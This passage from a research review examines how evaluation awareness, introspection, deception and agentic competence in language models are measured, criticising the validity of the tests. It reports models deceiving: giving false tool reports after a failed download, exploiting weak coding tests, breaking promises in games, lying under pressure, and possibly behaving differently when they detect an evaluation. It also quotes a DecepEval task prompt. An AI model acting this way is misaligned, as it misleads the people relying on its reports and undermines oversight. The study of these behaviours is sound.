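Evaluation prompts often look like exam questions, so a model could do well on the transcripts just by recognising that format. To check this, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which exam-style and casual wording each appear in both evaluations and real use. Several models that had detected evaluations well on the transcripts fell to chance, including Gemma 2 9B (from 0.676 to 0.508) and Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.644 to 0.491). Among exam-style prompts, both correctly labelled over 90% of those from evaluations but almost none of those from real use. The best score on this test was 0.622, from a model with 1 billion parameters, although models that small were near chance on the transcripts.

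Nayan and colleagues then took one headline score per model from each of six tests and correlated them. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. The transcript score correlated at −0.18 with the format-controlled score and at −0.11 with the score of a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to distinguish evaluation from real use.

With 32 models, even a correlation of 0.34 would not be significant, so the confidence intervals are more informative than the number of significant results. The correlation between the transcript test and its format-controlled counterpart is −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.18, which rules out close agreement.

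This does not show that evaluation awareness consists of several abilities. Eight of the ten format-controlled scores in the paper lie between 0.45 and 0.56. If nearly every model is close to guessing, a test cannot rank them by ability, so its scores will not correlate with anything that depends on that ability. The transcript test may mostly measure recognition of format, and these models may have little evaluation awareness beyond that. To show that there are two abilities, a researcher would need at least two tests of each that agree with one another.

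The scores also depend heavily on wording. One of the other tests uses 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, in which a model must decide whether it is in testing or deployment. Neutral paraphrases of these questions significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models and raised that of some others. Telling models that they were being tested lowered the transcript scores of 21 models and raised those of 14. If a score changes this much with phrasing, its reliability across phrasings is low. Applying Spearman's correction for low reliability would give somewhat stronger correlations than those observed, but it would not make a negative correlation positive.

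### The one strong correlation

The only significant correlation (−0.79) is between the transcript score and how much the framing of a harmful request changes a model's response. Nayan and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models best at detection are the least swayed by framing. The correlation remains after they control for model size (−0.77) and when they include only instruction-tuned models (−0.74).

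This result is odd if models behave differently in a test because they recognise it, since the models that recognise tests best should then change their behaviour most. A simpler explanation is that some models refuse nearly all harmful requests, regardless of framing. Such models would appear to change their behaviour little whether or not they recognised a test, and controlling for model size does not remove this effect.

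The framing test may not measure evaluation awareness very well. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% under the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. The first drop is consistent with models behaving better under observation, but models that behaved well only because they expected a test should have complied more when told the situation was real. Both statements may instead act as reminders that the answer matters.

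The findings also depended on the scoring method. Of 140 framing effects, 21 were significant when another language model graded the responses, but only one was significant when a program searched the same responses for keywords.

### Internal signals and outward behaviour

Probes could detect that a model recognises a test even when its behaviour doesn't show it. If probes and behavioural tests measure the same ability, models with a clear internal signal should usually be better at telling evaluation from deployment when asked.

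*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared an internal probe with the answers given by 11 models. Both measurements used the same 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, so differences in content cannot explain a disagreement between them. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the strongest internal signal, with a probe AUROC of 0.873, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions, and only 51% of those answers were correct. Gemma 2 2B had a probe AUROC of 0.756 and answered 77% correctly. Across all 11 models, the ranks on the two measures correlate at −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75 to 0.40. The sample is too small to establish a negative relation, but there is no sign of a positive one.

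Probe scores from different sets of prompts may not agree well either. Nayan and colleagues report probe scores for ten Gemma models on both the Situational Awareness Dataset and the format-controlled prompts. The models' ranks on the two sets correlate at 0.39, with an interval from about −0.31 to 0.82.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied four facets of models' ability to recognize when they are being tested, using six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. They looked for an internal signal, checked whether models mentioned being tested, added that signal to the models' activations to steer them, and followed two models through successive stages of training. In every model, a probe could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

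A language model graded 3,000 outputs from each tested model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation), and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. The correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and the grade of the output was below 0.19 for every model and layer.

That figure needs a different reading from the correlations in the other two studies, because it compares prompts within a model instead of comparing models. It also has a low ceiling. If a share p of outputs scores above 0, and nearly all of those receive the same grade, a rank correlation with the probe cannot exceed about

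√(3p(1 − p)).

For Qwen3-32B, p was 5.3%, so the correlation could be at most about 0.39, and the observed 0.19 is nearly half of that. For Nemotron3-49B, p was 0.17%, so even a perfect internal signal would have reached a correlation of only 0.07. Comparing the probe with random directions in the activations is more informative. For four of the six models, the best random direction correlated with the grades at least as strongly as the probe did. For Qwen3-32B, the best random direction reached 0.13, not far below the probe's 0.19.

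Steering the tested models along the probe's direction made them mention evaluation more often. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the internal signal can influence what a model writes, even though it hardly predicts which outputs mention evaluation.

A high probe score may also reflect features of the text more than any awareness in the model. In one experiment by Nayan and colleagues, a probe maintained an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts that cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 58% to 34%. They take this as evidence that the model's representation persists when its behaviour breaks down. But two of the three rewrites only added instructions before the question, so a probe that had learned to recognise benchmark-style questions would do equally well on them.

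### Size and evaluation awareness

If evaluation awareness were part of general capability, it should grow fairly steadily with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported just such a pattern. They trained probes on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and measured how far the AUROC at each model's best layer was from 0.5. They describe the results as a power law,

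distance from 0.5 = k · Nᵃ,

where N is the number of parameters and k and a are constants. They give no estimate of a and no measure of how well the curve fits. A power law could only hold over a limited range anyway, since the AUROC cannot be more than 0.5 away from chance.

The measure overstates awareness. It uses the absolute distance from 0.5, so a probe that gets the answer backwards counts as evidence of awareness, and it uses only the best layer, which favors lucky results. With 400 questions, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.03, so a model with no signal could easily have a best layer several hundredths from chance. Larger models usually have more layers, which adds a slight upward trend with size.

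The choice of models matters more. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen family, whose scores did not rise with model size, because those models might have seen benchmark questions in training. Manek tested this explanation on Qwen 2.5. Given the first 60% of a question, the models could not complete it, and they predicted the questions less well than similar text. Neither result suggests simple memorisation, though the models could still have learned from general discussion of AI testing.

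The pattern does not hold when Qwen is included. Manek's probe scores for Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and partly recovered in the two largest models. Scores for Gemma 2 fell with each increase in size, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion.

The probe results of Nayan and colleagues offer a check on both studies, because they use a similar method and questions from the same dataset:

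| Instruction-tuned family | Parameters (billions) | Best-layer AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.86, 0.70 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 0.71, 0.66, 0.68 |
| Qwen3 (without extended reasoning) | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73, 0.68 |

Gemma 3, of which Chaudhary and colleagues had included five sizes, is the only family in the table whose rise with model size is clearly larger than the likely error. Manek found a fall between the two smaller Gemma 2 models, but it does not reappear here, so the trends within families are uncertain too. Together, the three studies do not support a general law relating results to model size, and they do not show whether the differences between families come from training or from the probes.

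All of these models are open, because a probe needs access to a model's activations. The largest has 70 billion parameters. Tests of evaluation awareness might agree more closely on frontier models if those models no longer depend on superficial cues such as an exam format.

### Introspection and metacognition

Self-reasoning requires a model to know something about itself before it can use that knowledge in a task. Related research on metacognition and introspection tests this more basic ability. Studies of metacognition test whether a system can monitor and control its internal states, such as its confidence, while studies of introspection test whether it can report those states or predict its own behavior.

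*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts two tests from research on animals. In both, a model has to act on self-knowledge and cannot succeed by talking about it convincingly. In the Delegate Game, the model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test. In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and must give a different one. To do so reliably, it has to work out what it would have said.

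Many models had some success in the Delegate Game. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, Ackerman found partial correlations of at most 0.3 between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it chose to answer it in the game. Few models succeeded on all four sets of questions, so results varied even within this one test.

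Different models did well on the Second Chance Game. Ackerman checked whether 12 models were using other strategies, such as choosing at random or picking an implausible option. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did well on both multiple-choice sets in a way those strategies could not explain. Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's own answer is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one.

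Part of the difference may come from propensity, though. OpenAI's models tended strongly to answer questions themselves, and some models tended not to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record. Such a model would do badly in the Delegate Game however well it could predict its own mistakes, but it could still do well in the Second Chance Game, which has no teammate.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) introduces a broader suite, Introspect-Bench, with four tasks that models must do without reasoning step by step. A model has to predict a particular word of its future answer, predict how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which of several similar prompts led to one of its outputs, and guess a secret word from clues it wrote itself.

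They also asked other models to make the same predictions. If introspection were only general knowledge of how language models behave, other models should predict a model as well as it predicts itself. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models did (p = 0.021). This comparison is a useful check of discriminant validity because it separates self-knowledge from general skill without relying on a correlation with another benchmark.

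Naphade and colleagues also claim that the four tasks capture distinct capabilities, because models that do well on one do not reliably do well on others. Their ten models are too few to show this. The six correlations between model rankings on different tasks range from −0.48 to 0.58, and with ten models a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant. Both negative correlations involve the clue task, on which every model scored above 90%, so small errors could easily change the ranking. The other three tasks correlate with one another at 0.58, 0.37 and 0.37, which is consistent with either a modest common ability or three separate ones.

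The two claims are in some tension. The more the tasks differ, the less reason there is to give what they measure a single name. If they differ a lot, a model's total score may depend mostly on which tasks the suite includes, even if every task requires some self-knowledge.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such tests show introspection at all. To count as introspection, they argue, a model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the input alone, which they call privileged access. The report must also come from a representation *of* the model's internal state, since every task a language model performs uses internal states in some way.

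The first experiments concern studies in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers derived from its own activations. In one study, the labels reflect whether the model relies more on a remembered fact or on a contradictory statement in the prompt. Llama 3 70B predicted one set of these labels with 46% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. A simple classifier that saw only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%, so predicting the labels this accurately did not require access to the model's activations.

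In another experiment, Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which researchers alter a model's activations and ask it whether they have done so. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected many of the alterations and raised few false alarms. The team then added trials in which only the prompt was unusual, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Both models often reported these as alterations to their internal states. They still could not tell the two cases apart when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt. The models may have detected that something was odd without knowing whether it was in the prompt or in their activations.

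Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests cannot establish introspection, not that models lack it. Introspect-Bench meets their standards somewhat better, because its comparison with other models bears directly on privileged access. But it does not meet their second condition, because a model could predict its next words by starting the computation that produces them, without representing that computation.

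For safety testing, the second condition may matter less than the first. A model that can anticipate its own answers could use that ability to avoid giving an incriminating one, whatever mechanism produces the ability. But if a test fails the first condition, a model could score highly by knowing a lot about its inputs, even if it knows nothing about itself.

### Does better reasoning bring awareness with it?

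These weak and inconsistent correlations fit poorly with the argument in *The Reasoning Trap* that a model which reasons better about the world will also reason better about itself. Sahoo and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A model could deduce facts about its situation from premises it already has. It could learn, by induction, patterns that distinguish evaluators from ordinary users. It could also use abduction, or inference to the best explanation, to infer what kind of system it is from its own behavior.

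In their example of deduction, the model starts from the premise that safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions. The current conversation fits this pattern, so the model infers that it is probably being evaluated. It then adds the premise that developers retrain models that fail, and infers that failing could lead to its own modification.

The first step is not a valid deduction, because ordinary conversations can also become more sensitive. It is an inference about probability, and it depends on how common evaluations are. Suppose that 90% of evaluations follow the pattern and 5% of ordinary conversations do. If 1% of conversations are evaluations, the probability that this one is an evaluation is

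(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%.

If half of all conversations are evaluations, it is about 95%. Two models that reason perfectly could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they know different things about their own situation, and better reasoning helps a model use such knowledge but does not supply it.

Sahoo and colleagues also propose that deduction, induction and abduction reinforce one another. They make the gain in awareness proportional to (1 + d)(1 + i)(1 + a) − 1, where d, i and a are the respective improvements in the three kinds of reasoning. They infer that balanced improvement is disproportionately dangerous, but the formula implies only a small difference. Improving each kind by 10% gives 33%, while improving one by 30% gives 30%.

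Nayan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with and without extended reasoning before they answered. The models' scores on the transcripts differed by less than 0.015 between the two conditions at every size. This counts against a strong form of the argument, in which more reasoning brings a visible gain in awareness. It does not refute the formal version, which requires a gain only if reasoning improves enough. Spotting the format of a transcript may need little reasoning, and a test that required a long chain of inference about the model's own circumstances could give a different result.

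### The review's verdict on situational awareness

If Sahoo and colleagues are right, scores on situational awareness tests should closely follow general capability, so the tests would have little discriminant validity. Uuk and colleagues raised this problem in their review, which covered agency, situational awareness, strategic deception, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations), persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation.

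The raters marked each study as reasonable, questionable or insufficient on each of the three kinds of validity they examined, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study's evidence counted as speculative if any rating was "insufficient". Otherwise, it counted as weak if most ratings were "questionable" and strong if most were "reasonable". The raters then combined the studies of each property, taking into account whether each study's evidence was for or against the property being present.

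The review included six studies of situational awareness, three in favour and three against. The only study in the review whose evidence counted as strong, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), found that models failed tasks that required them to understand and act on their own situation. Two weaker studies in favour kept the overall verdict at "weakly implausible". The third study in favour, by Needham and colleagues, supplied the transcripts for Nayan's main test. The reviewers rated the Needham study's construct validity insufficient because models might recognise published benchmark questions from their training. The later finding that strong detectors do no better than chance once format is controlled is another reason for caution about that test.

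Their complaint about discriminant validity is that the studies do not separate self-knowledge from memorised text, calibration or consistent behaviour. They note, for instance, that scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam. They count the study that introduced the dataset as evidence against situational awareness, but the correlation is a reason to doubt that the test measures something separate from general knowledge, not a reason to think that models lack the ability.

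The verdict also depends on how strict the raters are, ranging from "highly implausible" under stricter scoring to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. Situational awareness is the only one of the eight properties for which the evidence changes direction in this way.

The verdict does not cover models released after mid-2025, and Apollo Research's difficulty in testing Claude 4.6 suggests that evaluation awareness, at least, has become much more visible since then. The criticism about discriminant validity is less likely to become outdated, because higher scores on both situational awareness and general knowledge would not show that the two are separate. To resolve it, researchers would need to give a varied set of models at least two situational awareness tests in different formats and a good measure of general capability, then check whether the situational awareness tests still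 agree after controlling for general capability.

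## Deception as a skill and as a tendency

More capable models are usually better at deceiving (a capability), but whether they also deceive more often (a propensity) depends on the test.

### Skill at deceiving on request

Most of the evidence on skill comes from puzzles and games where models succeed by lying. Hagendorff (2024) gave models goals that they could reach only by misleading another character, and newer models did much better than older ones. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts this as evidence of a growing capability, but points out that the prompts stated the facts and what the other character knew. A model could therefore succeed by ordinary reasoning about the text of the prompt. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, similarly summarise earlier research as showing that models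 that do better on reasoning tasks are also better at deceiving when prompted.

*SocialGym* (2026) allows a check of discriminant validity. It rates ten models by their results against one another in a range of games, then rates them again using only the games that require a particular skill, such as deception. The deception ratings put 43 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the overall ratings. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, is (43 − 2)/45 = 0.91.

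That figure probably overstates the case, because the overall ratings include the deception games. Six games with hidden roles reproduce the overall ranking by themselves, so the overall rating may largely measure how well models deceive and detect deception. Matrix games, in which players choose from a table of payoffs, gave a somewhat different order, reversing five of the 26 pairs of models they separated.

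Rankings of deception skill also depend on the prompt. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had models play the mafioso in a small version of the party game Mafia, where the mafioso wins by escaping the town's vote. When they replaced the whole prompt with a shorter one, the models' new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.5 ± 0.2. They consider this an extreme change, so minor rewording should matter less. Even so, a model's score from one set of games reflects how well it handles that prompt as well as how well it deceives.

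### Nine models and three kinds of task

In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency to deceive in nine frontier models. Their benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks in three families: using tools and reporting the results, writing code that must pass tests, and doing long pieces of work in which the facts change along the way. Each pair has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity or a conflict between goals as an inducement to deceive.

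In one tool-use task, an agent must fetch the inspection record for an aircraft repair, but the download fails with an explicit error message. The neutral version asks for a routine status report. The induced version instead tells the agent, "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." An honest agent reports the failure, while a deceptive one gives a location for a file it never received. Since the agent has seen the error message, a false report can't be due to ignorance, though it could still be due to carelessness.

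Inducements raised the rate of deception for every model in every family. With inducements, the rate averaged 51% in tool use, 37% in coding and 87% in long tasks.

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on the closest available capability benchmarks. Under inducement, more capable models generally deceived less in tool use but tended to deceive slightly more in coding. In long tasks, many rates were too close to 100% for capability to make much visible difference. Models of similar capability also behaved very differently. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores on the long-task benchmark, but GLM deceived in 94% of the induced long tasks and GPT in 48%.

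If models have a general tendency to deceive, the three families should rank them in a similar order. Xu and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the correlations below are a new calculation from their published rates. For rankings without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For neutral coding and long tasks, the squared differences add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180/720 = 0.75.

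| Families compared | Neutral versions | Induced versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use and coding | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Tool use and long tasks | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Coding and long tasks | 0.75 | −0.30 |

With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant. Only one of the six correlations does, and it depends on one developer's models. Anthropic's three models had the three highest neutral rates in both coding and long tasks. Among the other six models, that correlation is 0.31.

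The sample is too small to rule out a common tendency. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.13, for example, runs from about −0.74 to 0.60. But summarising a model's deceptiveness in one number would require much better evidence of convergent validity than this.

Having too few tasks explains little of the disagreement between tool use and coding. The 550 tool-use pairs come from 55 scenarios with ten variants each. Even if the ten variants added no more information than one, the standard error of a model's rate would be below 7 percentage points, and the induced rates range from 27% to 81%. The number of tasks matters more for the long tasks, where five of the nine models deceived in at least 94% of the induced versions, so small differences decide the order of those five. Content may also matter, because the coding family counts exploiting a weak test as deception, and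 willingness to cheat on a test may not be the same trait as willingness to give a false report.

Neutral rates also predict induced rates poorly within the same family. By the same method, the two rates correlate at 0.48 in tool use, 0.63 in coding and −0.10 in long tasks. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the neutral long tasks and in nearly all of the induced ones.

Adding inducements can reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements from one to four in some tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 5's rate of deception fell from 59% to 19%. Its refusal rate rose from 24% to 57%, perhaps because the additional inducements made the deceptive purpose more obvious.

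*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) ranks models quite differently from DecepEval. It puts four agents in a game with three rooms that contain food and a fourth that deducts a point. Only one agent knows which room is the bad one, and nobody tells it to lie. Eight models each played this role 49 times, and their rates of deception ranged from 6% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest rate, yet it had deceived more than GPT-5.6 Sol in five of DecepEval's six combinations of task family and condition. Claude Opus 5 deceived in every run, although it had the second-lowest rate of the nine models in DecepEval's induced tool-use tasks.

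Definitions explain some of this, because Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive even if it only keeps quiet about the bad room. But they cannot explain the behavior of Claude Opus 5, which proposed the bad room to another agent in 90% of its runs.

### Whether better reasoners lie more often

Taylor and Bergen found that better reasoners lie more when lying helps them win. In their experiment, 18 models played a game for points. The model secretly chose A or B and sent a message to the other player, who then chose. In the main version, the model won if the choices matched and the other player won if they differed, so the model gained by misrepresenting its choice. In one comparison version, nobody could win points. In another, the other player chose before the message arrived, so lying achieved nothing. A third was cooperative, so both players could win.

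For each model, Taylor and Bergen subtracted the rate of false messages in a comparison version from the rate in the main version. They then correlated this difference with scores on two reasoning tests, using the 17 models that were still available. Four of the six correlations were significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. The intervals are wide. For a correlation of 0.57, the interval is about 0.11 to 0.83.

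The difference measures how strongly a model's lying responds to incentives, not how often it lies, so a model that sent false messages half the time in every version would score zero. Taylor and Bergen also report that the more capable models misrepresented their choices more often overall. Model size does not seem to be the main reason, since rates followed no clear trend across four sizes of Gemma 3. Training for reasoning may matter more. The reasoning versions of a Qwen model and a Mistral model lied far more in the main game than the ordinary versions.

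*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports an effect in the opposite direction. It finds that models recommend deception less often when they reason before answering, and even less often when they reason for longer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It asks a model a factual question several times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes. It also uses a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while a sincere statement of a false belief counts as honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. On a test like TruthfulQA, larger models would score higher for knowing more, and the results could fail to show that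 they lie more under pressure.

A fourth experiment distinguishes how often models lie from how openly they acknowledge it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned nine models public promises in six games and then let them choose their real moves in private. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Another model then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for awareness of the deception. Models with similar rates of lying could differ sharply in awareness, and most broken promises came with little or no sign of it. This awareness is much narrower than situational awareness, because it concerns only whether the model's written reasoning shows that it is breaking its promise.

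### How skill affects the measured tendency

Some of the conflict between these results may arise because a model needs skill to lie for gain. It has to notice that a lie would pay, and then it has to be willing to tell it:

rate of lying = P(notices that a lie would pay) × P(lies, having noticed).

General capability should make a model more likely to detect an opportunity to gain by lying, but need not make it more likely to lie once it detects one. Suppose a weak model detects 30% of its opportunities and lies in 80% of those, while a strong model detects 95% and lies in 40%. The weak model lies in 24% of all its opportunities and the strong one in 38%, although the strong one is half as likely to lie when it detects an opportunity.

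This could explain why better reasoners lied more in Taylor and Bergen's games but not consistently in DecepEval. Taylor and Bergen's models ranged from one with a billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, so they probably differed considerably in how often they identified that a lie would help. The frontier models in DecepEval may nearly all identify this, in which case they would differ mainly in their tendency to lie when it would help. That tendency depends on each developer's training, so it need not correlate with capability.

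The promise-breaking results contain a clear example of skill affecting the measured tendency. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises, at 29% of scenarios, while the other eight models broke between 54% and 68%. But its low rate seems to reflect poor arithmetic more than honesty. In one of the games, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives

payoff = 3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort).

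A player who has promised 5 when everyone else has promised 2 will get 6 − 10 = −4 by keeping the promise. Dropping to 2 raises the player's payoff to 6 − 4 = 2 without lowering anyone else's. With three players, a player could gain by breaking a promise without harming the others in 30 of 36 scenarios. GPT-5 did so in all 30 and Qwen3-30B in one. Qwen3-30B was not strongly committed to keeping promises, since in another game it broke its promise in all six scenarios, even though this lowered its own expected payoff in three of them.

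MASK's honesty score has a related problem because it depends partly on how often a model has a consistent belief. If a model gives inconsistent answers to the neutral questions, it has no clear belief to contradict, so Ren and colleagues do not count its statement as a lie. Suppose two models contradict half of the beliefs they hold, but one has a consistent belief on 60% of the questions and the other on 90%. They lie on 30% and 45% of the questions, so their honesty scores are 70% and 55%. The more knowledgeable model looks less honest, although both are equally willing to lie. This could explain some of the −0.60 correlation between honesty score and training computation. Dividing the number of lies by the number of questions on which a model has a belief would show how much.

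Lack of skill can also look like deception. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models whether one person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances. They gave a model a higher score for deceptive behaviour if it got a hard question wrong but answered a simpler, related one correctly. They acknowledged that a model guessing on hard questions would do the same, so they also scored consistent bias towards one kind of answer. Both scores rose with difficulty in most models. However, a model that loses track of long chains and tends to err in one direction would score highly on both, even if it had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

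The goal in the prompt also affects how much models deceive. Taylor and Bergen told models to earn as many points for themselves as possible, and lying helped them do that. In DecepEval's aircraft-repair task, the agent's instructions are to base its report on what the tool returned. A model that follows instructions more closely therefore has a reason to lie more in the game and less in the repair task. This may partly explain why more capable models deceived less in tool use.

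### Whether deception requires situational awareness

Raman and colleagues treat situational awareness as a precursor to deception, which makes most sense if deception requires it. Whether it does depends on the kind of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for strategic deception: the system must have an objective, represent that misleading someone would advance that objective, and choose its output for that reason. Uuk and colleagues found no firm evidence of strategic deception in their review.

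A model can meet these requirements without knowing that it is an AI or that anyone is testing it. To mislead the other player in Taylor and Bergen's game, it needs only the rules and the order of moves, which are in the prompt. Gemma 3 12B sent significantly more false messages when they could help it win than when no points were at stake, although open models of about that size mostly score close to chance on evaluation-awareness tests that control for format. Situational awareness is more plausibly required for a model to deceive its evaluators, because it can hardly plan to mislead them without knowing that they exist.

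Even where it is plausible that situational awareness is a precondition of deception, a correlation coefficient is a bad way to test the claim. If the claim is true, no model should combine low awareness with a high rate of deception. Models with high awareness could have any rate of deception, because a model that is able to deceive its evaluators may still be honest with them. The points on a plot of deception against awareness therefore need not lie near a straight line, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely they do.

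Three invented samples of 40 models show how misleading the correlation can be. Each model is either aware or unaware, and either deceives its evaluators or does not:

| Sample | Aware, deceives | Aware, honest | Unaware, deceives | Unaware, honest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0.22 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0.90 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 0.80 |

No unaware model deceives in sample A or B, so both fit the precondition, but their correlations are 0.22 and 0.90. With 40 models, 0.22 is not statistically significant. Sample C has a high correlation, but its two unaware deceivers would refute the precondition if the measurements were accurate. An evaluator who looked only at the correlations would reject the precondition in sample A and accept it in sample C.

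An empty corner can also occur by chance. In sample A, 30 of the 40 models are aware and only five deceive. If deception were unrelated to awareness, there would still be about a 22% chance that all five deceivers were aware. In sample B, which has many deceivers and many unaware models, that chance is practically zero. An empty corner therefore means little unless the sample includes plenty of both.

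Measurement error has the opposite effect and wrongly puts models in the corner for low awareness and high deception. An aware model may do badly on an awareness test because of the test's format, and a model may produce a misleading statement without any deceptive purpose. Shkolnikov illustrates the second error with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system trades and denies it a quarter of the time, although nothing in it chooses the denial for its effect on anyone. A few models in the corner are therefore weak evidence against awareness being a precondition for deception, unless they deceive repeatedly and more often when deception benefits them.

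General capability also complicates the test. Weak models may be both unaware of their situation and too unskilled to deceive anyone, so researchers might find no unaware models that deceive, even if awareness played no part in deception. Comparing only models of similar capability would help, but very few highly capable models may lack situational awareness. Researchers might have to train models that could deceive competently but did not know their own situation, and then see whether these models still misled their evaluators.

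## Whether general scores predict agentic competence

Testers have scored many more models on agentic competence than on situational awareness or deception, partly because customers pay for models that can do long pieces of work. With this much data, researchers can go beyond correlations. They can withhold the scores on an agentic test, predict them from the models' other scores, and see how far off the predictions are. A common measure of success is

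R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the real scores),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time. If agentic tests re-measure one general skill, a single general score should predict everything about them except noise.

### Four work-like benchmarks among twelve

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a factor analysis and a prediction test on a leaderboard that the company Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. The leaderboard had 421 usable configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

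Four of the benchmarks resemble paid or agentic work. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 is a command-line test, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking are successors to the tool-use test τ-Bench. The other eight benchmarks cover science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The four work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. Parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor. A single factor would account for all of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

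Zhu then subtracted the scores predicted from each model's release date, much as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* had done with model size. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, but the size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

The 74.5% figure probably understates how dominant the general dimension is. The three factors account for 10.45 of the 12 units of variance in the scores, which leaves 1.55 units specific to single benchmarks. The first principal component, which is close to a plain average of the benchmarks, has a variance of 9.53. Averaging twelve benchmarks removes most of what is specific to each, so only about a twelfth of the 1.55 units, or 0.13, is left in that component. The component's other 9.4 units are about 90% of the 10.45 units of common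 variance. Zhu's own figure rose to 90.2% with one row per base model, which reduced the sample only from 96 to 89. It was also above 90% in versions that used ranks or transformed scores.

After the adjustment for release date, parallel analysis again kept one factor, so the four work-like benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors, the four benchmarks loaded together on one of them, at 0.50 to 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on that factor at 0.82, as did a general knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, at 0.69. The knowledge test's loading was higher than those of τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Even forcing three factors therefore gives only weak support for a distinct agentic ability.

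### Predicting each benchmark from the other eleven

Zhu tested prediction by withholding one benchmark at a time and dividing the models into five groups. A program learned from four groups how scores on the withheld benchmark relate to scores on the other eleven, then predicted the withheld scores for the fifth group. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the fifth group, so they contained no information about its models. The table gives the average R² for the four work-like benchmarks.

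| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.46 |
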